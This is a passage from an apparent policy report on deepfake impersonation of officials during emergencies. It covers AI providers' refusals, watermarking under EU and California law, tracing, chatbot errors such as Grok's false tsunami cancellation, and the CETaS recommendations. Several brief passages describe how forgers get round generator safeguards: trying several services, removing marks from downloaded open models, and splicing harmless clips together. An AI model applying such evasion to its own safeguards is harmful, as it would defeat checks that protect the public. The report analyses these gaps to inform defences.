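An official who wants to suppress the truth can also use any power to suppress fakes of officials. This would give legal force to the liar's dividend, the benefit of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, a county manager might delay an evacuation and then claim that a genuine recording of his decision is a voice clone. Under a rule like India's, he could file an impersonation complaint and might have the recording removed within two hours, before a reporter had found another witness. Under a law like Singapore's, a minister who believed him could attach an official correction to the recording.

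In an emergency, this would also be a safety problem, because the recording might be the only sign that the evacuation order should have gone out an hour earlier.

Some of the safeguards in these regimes would help. The EU requires the Commission's decisions to be published, which lets outsiders see what the Commission asked for. Britain has refused to give anyone the power to declare a crisis, which protects critics but makes the response patchy. Oh and colleagues would amplify official messages instead of removing anyone else's, and would keep signing powers away from politicians. They are right to worry about political support, noting that the Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board and the Stanford Internet Observatory both faced fierce accusations of partisan censorship and lost their funding.

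Officials can also abuse amplification. An emergency agency that answers to the governor could send a properly signed message playing down a chemical leak, and platforms would put it above residents' videos of the smoke. The public report that Oh and colleagues propose would cover how well the technology worked and how many people the messages reached. Someone outside the agency should add an assessment of whether the messages were true.

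A rule for removing impersonations could include stronger protection against false complaints by requiring the official to deny the recording publicly and under penalty of perjury. The platform would keep a copy for a court and for the person who posted it. It would restore the post after 48 hours unless someone independent had confirmed that the recording was fake. This would give a sheriff who had been impersonated enough time to evacuate people. An official who lied about a real recording would be committing a crime and could keep it offline for two days at most.

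## What AI providers must do, and what is proposed for emergencies

A platform deals with a fake video of a sheriff only after someone uploads it. An AI provider, a company that offers a generative AI model or a product built on one, can act earlier. It can refuse to imitate the sheriff, or embed a hidden mark in the video that software can detect later. It can also help the county trace a clip, and limit what its chatbot tells residents who ask whether an evacuation is still in effect. European and Californian law now covers marking in some detail but barely addresses refusals, tracing or chatbots.

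### Refusing to imitate an official

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule requiring providers to refuse requests for a real official's face or voice. But since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). A similar ban on fake official orders would be harder to apply, because the same video of a sheriff announcing an evacuation could be a hoax, a scene from a drama or part of a training exercise.

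Whether an AI tool refuses to depict a public figure depends mostly on the company's own policies, which change often. OpenAI's image generator used to decline requests that named a public figure. In March 2025 the company began allowing images of adult public figures, who could opt out. When it released the video model Sora 2 six months later, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had agreed to appear.

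Such policies protect presidents better than sheriffs. A sheriff is unlikely to opt out before the first fake appears, and a filter built around famous names and faces would probably not recognise most of the roughly 3,000 US sheriffs in an uploaded photograph.

Tests of voice-cloning services have been discouraging, though they are old by AI standards. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked six services to imitate eight American and European politicians speaking five false sentences each. It got a convincing clip in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. One of the sentences told people not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations, which is close to a false emergency order. In March 2025 Consumer Reports found that four of six voice-cloning companies had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned.

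Even much better filters would leave a gap, because a forger can try several services. Suppose each of six services blocks 80% of attempts, and their filters fail independently. The chance that at least one of them produces the fake governor is

1 − 0.8^6 = 74%

A single service with no filter would raise that to 100%. Unless its competitors adopt similar policies, one company's policy mainly determines which company the forger uses.

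### Marking what a generator makes

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Reed Smith describes the duty as extended to 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, that extension applied only to systems already on the market before 2 August, and later ones had to comply immediately. Both dates have now passed, so the duty covers all systems.

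A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material, so software that steadies a shaky video of the governor might not have to add a mark. It also exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime.

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. But the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A teenager who fakes a video of the sheriff for fun may therefore have no duty under the Act to label it, and a foreign intelligence service that has this duty will ignore it.

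The Commission's voluntary code, published on 10 June, explains how to comply with the Act. Slaughter and May (2026) note that it separates mandatory measures ("will") from recommended and optional ones. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part on marking (European Commission, 2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The list does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or Alibaba, whose Qwen team released the voice cloner Qwen3-TTS. Both must still obey the Act where it applies to them, but they cannot cite the code as evidence of compliance.

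Although the deadlines are set, 凤凰网 reports that the EU is still working on common marking standards and on rules that would let one company's detector read another's marks. Poland's AI office, which the same article describes as the first complete national enforcement body, only began work on 28 October.

*Governing Harms from Deepfakes in Crisis Situations* (Tsetsura, Murtuza and colleagues, 2025) compares disclosure laws, including California's SB 942. The law covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. Providers must let users add a visible label, and must embed a hidden, lasting mark that gives the company's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. In 2025 legislators moved the law's start from January to August 2026 and added a rule, due in January 2027, that forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping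 such records. The rule may be the more valuable change for emergency agencies, because platforms have often removed this evidence from official videos.

Identifying AI-generated forged documents depends on marks in their text, which Europe requires and California doesn't. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models. A mark hidden in the choice of words could help identify a long advisory like the one forged in Governor Reeves's name. It would be little use in a fake 90-character alert, because software needs a fairly long passage to find the pattern. A forger could also type the alert without using AI.

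### Tracing a clip

SB 942 requires AI providers to offer a free public tool that reads the marks their own systems embed in content. A county employee could upload a deepfake of the sheriff and learn which system made it and when, but not who made it, because the law bars the tool from showing personal information. For anything more, the county would have to ask the provider for its records.

The provider's answer would rarely be needed to establish that the video is fake if the sheriff is present and denies making it, but it matters more when he can't be reached. The provider could also suspend the account before its owner makes a second version, and it may have the genuine footage that the forger uploaded.

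American law lets many communications companies disclose user data voluntarily, without a warrant, if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but it does not require them to take emergency calls. Impostors can also exploit a line set up for such calls. In 2021 hackers obtained user data from Apple and Meta by sending forged emergency requests in the name of police. A provider should therefore call back on a number it already has, as the emergency manager did with the cloned governor.

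China has gone furthest in making providers keep and hand over evidence. Its 2023 rules on deepfake services require providers to remove illegal or harmful synthetic content, keep records and report promptly to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). These duties apply whether or not an emergency has been declared. The reports go mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the country's internet censor, so the records could help it find someone who made a satirical video of a mayor.

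### A chatbot cancels a tsunami alert

On 29 July 2025, after a powerful earthquake off Russia, Grok generated a false statement that the Pacific tsunami alerts had been cancelled. Beaty recounts the incident but does not say how many people read the answer or whether anyone went back to the shore.

*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) explains why chatbots are prone to such errors. An unfolding event is not in the model's training data, so the chatbot has to search the internet, where reliable information may not exist yet. It can then pick up viral posts and AI-generated images and confidently repeat their claims. Someone checking a warning may mistake this for independent confirmation. For example, a resident might see a fake post in which the sheriff cancels an evacuation, ask a chatbot about it, and get the same claim back because the chatbot has read the same post.

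Tsunami alerts are especially easy to get wrong because authorities may cancel them for one coast and keep them in force for another. A chatbot that finds a genuine cancellation for one country could wrongly apply it to another. It is unclear whether Grok made this mistake.

No specific rule in the EU or the United States requires a chatbot to show the official text of a warning or to stay silent about an event it can't verify. A general notice that answers may be unreliable would help some users but delay others who had received a correct answer. Suppose 1,000 residents below the dam ask a chatbot whether they still have to leave. It correctly tells 950 that they do and wrongly tells 50 that the order is over. If a notice leads half of each group to spend ten minutes checking, 25 people find out that they still have to leave, and 475 who already had the right answer are delayed by ten minutes.

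A provider could avoid most of that delay by attaching the notice only when the chatbot tells people the danger has passed. It could also block such answers unless the chatbot has found the cancellation itself. Software can look for one because the Common Alerting Protocol, the data format for official warnings, has a message type for cancellations. If it finds none, the chatbot can show the last official order and a link to whoever issued it.

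Some messaging apps have tried a more cautious design. In Taiwan, users of the app LINE can send a chatbot a link, which it compares with claims fact-checkers have already examined. If nothing matches, they can forward the message to a person. The service handled more than 230,000 submissions during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to Meta's review body. Such a chatbot is much less likely to invent a cancellation, but it would have no answer in the first half hour of a new hoax.

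### The CETaS report

The fullest proposals about AI and crises come from *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a February 2026 report from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald wrote the report (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*). They reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

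By one count, AI-related threats to information played a role in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, from the Southport murders in Britain to the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia. The count covers far more than fake officials. It includes, for example, AI-made songs after Southport that called on people to "hunt down" groups associated with the killer. After the shooting of Charlie Kirk in the United States, people ran the FBI's blurred pictures of a suspect through AI tools that invented facial details. That case is closer to impersonation, because the altered pictures seemed to come from the FBI but no longer showed what it had released.

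Only a few of the examples impersonate an official. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister apparently conceding defeat. A month later, a fake clip showed the country's defence minister claiming that Pakistan had warned Iran of Israel's coming attack. Stockwell's submission to the Oversight Board presents the second as a threat to diplomacy that would have been more serious if the clip had spread further. The figure of 15 shows that AI material is now common in crises, but not what share of crises involve it or how often a fake official causes harm.

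The evidence on chatbots also consists of individual errors and doesn't establish an error rate. Besides the cases from London and Bondi, Stockwell describes Grok mistaking old footage from an airport in Sudan for an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Grok also named an innocent man as Kirk's killer. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it called AI-made videos of missile strikes genuine, which could have confused civilians looking for safe areas. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025) records that Grok also misidentified key people in the Bondi attack.

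Nearly all of these errors come from one product, Grok. It answers many questions publicly on X, where researchers can see its mistakes, whereas most conversations with other chatbots are private. Grok may be worse than its competitors, or its mistakes may just be easier to find. Researchers could compare chatbots fairly by asking several of them the same questions every few minutes during a real emergency and checking the answers against the official record.

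CETaS makes several recommendations that bear on false orders:

- Chatbots should show a prominent warning when someone asks about an unfolding event. The Independent describes this as a pop-up telling users not to rely on the results.
- The British government should adopt a response plan for AI threats in a crisis, with indicators to monitor and severity thresholds for escalation.
- Government and AI companies should agree in advance how to share data quickly.
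- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, should set up new channels for sharing information about threats.

The thresholds would need careful design. A rule that escalates any fake with more than 100,000 views would have covered the fake clips of the two Ukrainian lawmakers, which reached about 130,000, but it would not cover a fake of a sheriff that circulated only in a town of 4,000. The British plan would also need an institution responsible for it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that responsibility for crisis communication, online safety and platform accountability is spread over several institutions, and that none is in charge of keeping reliable information visible.

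The report also describes ways AI can help counter false claims. Stockwell cites an analysis tool called SMART, which mapped where false claims about Southport were concentrated, and a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories. In a study of 2,000 believers, talking to the chatbot reduced their confidence in a theory by 20%, and in some cases the effect lasted two months. However, the chatbot relied on an established body of evidence, which would not be available in the first hour of a flood.

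### What changes when someone declares an emergency

AI providers' duties apparently don't change in an emergency. The marking duties in Europe and California are the same then as at any other time. Tsetsura and colleagues searched 32 laws, bills and policy documents, collected in late 2024 from the G7 countries, the EU, the UN and the Council of Europe, and found only one with a provision on deepfakes in disasters or violent conflict.

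The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, an American bill, would have punished people who removed a deepfake's label to cause violence or incite "violent or diplomatic conflict", if the fake posed a credible threat of doing so. The bill's duties did not depend on a declared emergency. The Congress considering it ended in January 2025 without passing it.

Tsetsura and colleagues probably overstate the gap slightly. Their sample included the EU's Digital Services Act, which contains a crisis power over very large platforms. They searched for relevant passages by using terms like "deepfake" and by using ChatGPT, and this method could easily miss an article of the law about crises that never uses the word. The crisis power might cover Grok, because Grok runs inside X, but it would not cover a company that only sells a voice-cloning tool.

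Some AI providers are subject to incident-reporting rules, with deadlines that suit investigators. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI promise to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The shortest deadline, two days, is 16 times as long as the three hours before the dam is expected to fail.

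California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to alert an authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports of less urgent incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to fires and floods. But the law defines critical safety incidents as dangers such as stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, so a deepfake of a sheriff would almost certainly not count.

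### Who is proposing more

Some of the ideas for emergencies come from identifiable organisations. Others seem to have no named author and only extend rules that exist elsewhere.

| Proposal | Origin |
|---|---|
| Chatbot warnings, severity thresholds, agreed data-sharing | CETaS |
| Legal power to direct AI companies and restrict access to models in a crisis | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank |
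| Compulsory reports of serious AI incidents to the British government | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| A national deepfake response team, with roles for journalists, moderators and community groups | Tsetsura and colleagues |
| Temporary limits on generating officials' likenesses | No named author; extends companies' own policies |
| A contact at each AI provider, open at all hours | No named author; extends the police channel that Ofcom asks of large platforms |
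| Immediate reports of faked official orders | No named author; extends existing incident reporting |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed a plan that would let the government obtain information from AI companies and direct their actions during an acute incident, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The plan is mainly meant for AI accidents and attacks in general, not impersonation. The power to restrict a model is a blunt response to one fake video. If an official used it to stop a popular model from generating more fake videos of governors during a flood, hospitals and emergency offices that relied on the same model could lose access to it.

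In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, argues that mandatory reports should cover only incidents above a certain severity, and that voluntary channels suit warning signs and near misses better. Its members would have to write the reports, so it has an interest in a high threshold. Its point is still sound, because a duty officer who receives 5,000 reports of parody videos may miss the report of a fake video that cancels an evacuation. It would help to require reports only when synthetic media impersonates an official, concerns a real place, and gives an instruction that people could act on within a day.

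### Open models, satire and translation

Once someone has downloaded an open model such as Qwen3-TTS to their own computer, its maker can no longer refuse a request, suspend an account or search the records. The AI Act's marking duty covers open-source systems, but a skilled user can remove the code that adds the mark. SB 942 requires providers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the marking, which gives the provider a legal claim but doesn't delete the copy. Every proposal in the table that depends on a provider's cooperation has this weakness. These proposals could still stop impulsive hoaxers, who are more likely to use an app than to install a model.

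A temporary ban on an official's likeness would also restrict satire. People have good reason to mock a governor who goes on holiday during a flood, and the ban would protect her when she most deserves criticism. European law requires satire to carry a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. In the United States, a compulsory ban would probably fail in court. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down California's law against deceptive election deepfakes after a man who had used a cloned voice to parody Kamala Harris challenged it.

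A narrower limit would let users generate the governor's face but block realistic clips in which she tells people to evacuate, stay, surrender or ignore an alert. It would still block a few jokes, and a determined forger could bypass it by generating harmless sentences and editing the words together, though that takes more time and skill than typing one prompt.

Likeness limits are hardest to apply to translation, because an official may want to clone their own voice. In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, defended robocalls in which a clone of his voice spoke languages he doesn't speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish. A sheriff could use the same technique to warn Spanish-speaking residents. A strict limit would block the sheriff, and an exemption for officials would require someone to quickly verify who was asking while impostors tried to claim it.

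The marking rules also affect the sheriff's dubbed video. In Europe, the software would have to mark it as AI-generated, and his office would probably have to label it as a deepfake. Both labels would be accurate, but either could persuade a Spanish-speaking family that the evacuation order was a hoax. The sheriff can avoid this by keeping his original voice and adding Spanish captions, or by asking a bilingual deputy to read the order. If no deputy can, a plainly synthetic stock voice is safer than a copy of his own.

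### Which recorded fakes these measures would have stopped

For most of the recorded cases nobody has published which tool the forger used, so the answers are partly guesses.

| Fake | A refusal to imitate the official | A mark in the file | A contact open at all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky, 2022 | Only if the forger needed a hosted service | Little use, since viewers could see the flaws | Little use, since Zelensky replied the same day |
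| Putin on the radio, 2023 | No, if a human mimic recorded it | No, since radio listeners can't check a file | No |
| Marcos audio, 2024 | Perhaps | Perhaps, if YouTube had read it and shown a label | Only after his staff had found the clip |
| Pakistani leaders and officers, 2025 | Perhaps | Perhaps, for platforms and foreign governments | Perhaps |
| Ukrainian lawmakers, 2026 | Only if the filter knew their faces | Little use on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels | Perhaps, to stop further clips |
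| Reeves letter, 2020 | No | No | No |
| Reeves advisory, 2026 | No, since it was a document | Perhaps, if the text or image kept a mark | Little use |

A limit that starts only with a declared emergency would have missed several of these cases. Ukraine was under martial law when the fake Zelensky appeared, but the Philippines had declared no emergency over the South China Sea in April 2024, and neither had Mississippi when someone forged the 2026 advisory. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* describes a 2023 deepfake of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, that seemed to disparage Remembrance commemorations shortly before a large protest, when the city was not in an emergency. A permanent but narrow limit on faked safety orders would cover more of the danger than a broad temporary one, and no one would have to activate it.

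The clearest case for refusals is the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, although it concerned an election rather than a disaster. The commercial service its maker used could have stopped him if it had recognised the president's voice. He was paid only $150, so he might not have bothered to look for another service.

Chatbot warnings would have prevented none of the fakes in the table, but they directly address the false tsunami cancellation, which came from Grok rather than a forger. xAI ran Grok itself, so it had control that a developer lacks over a downloaded model. It could have made Grok show the warning centre's latest notice whenever someone asked about the alert.
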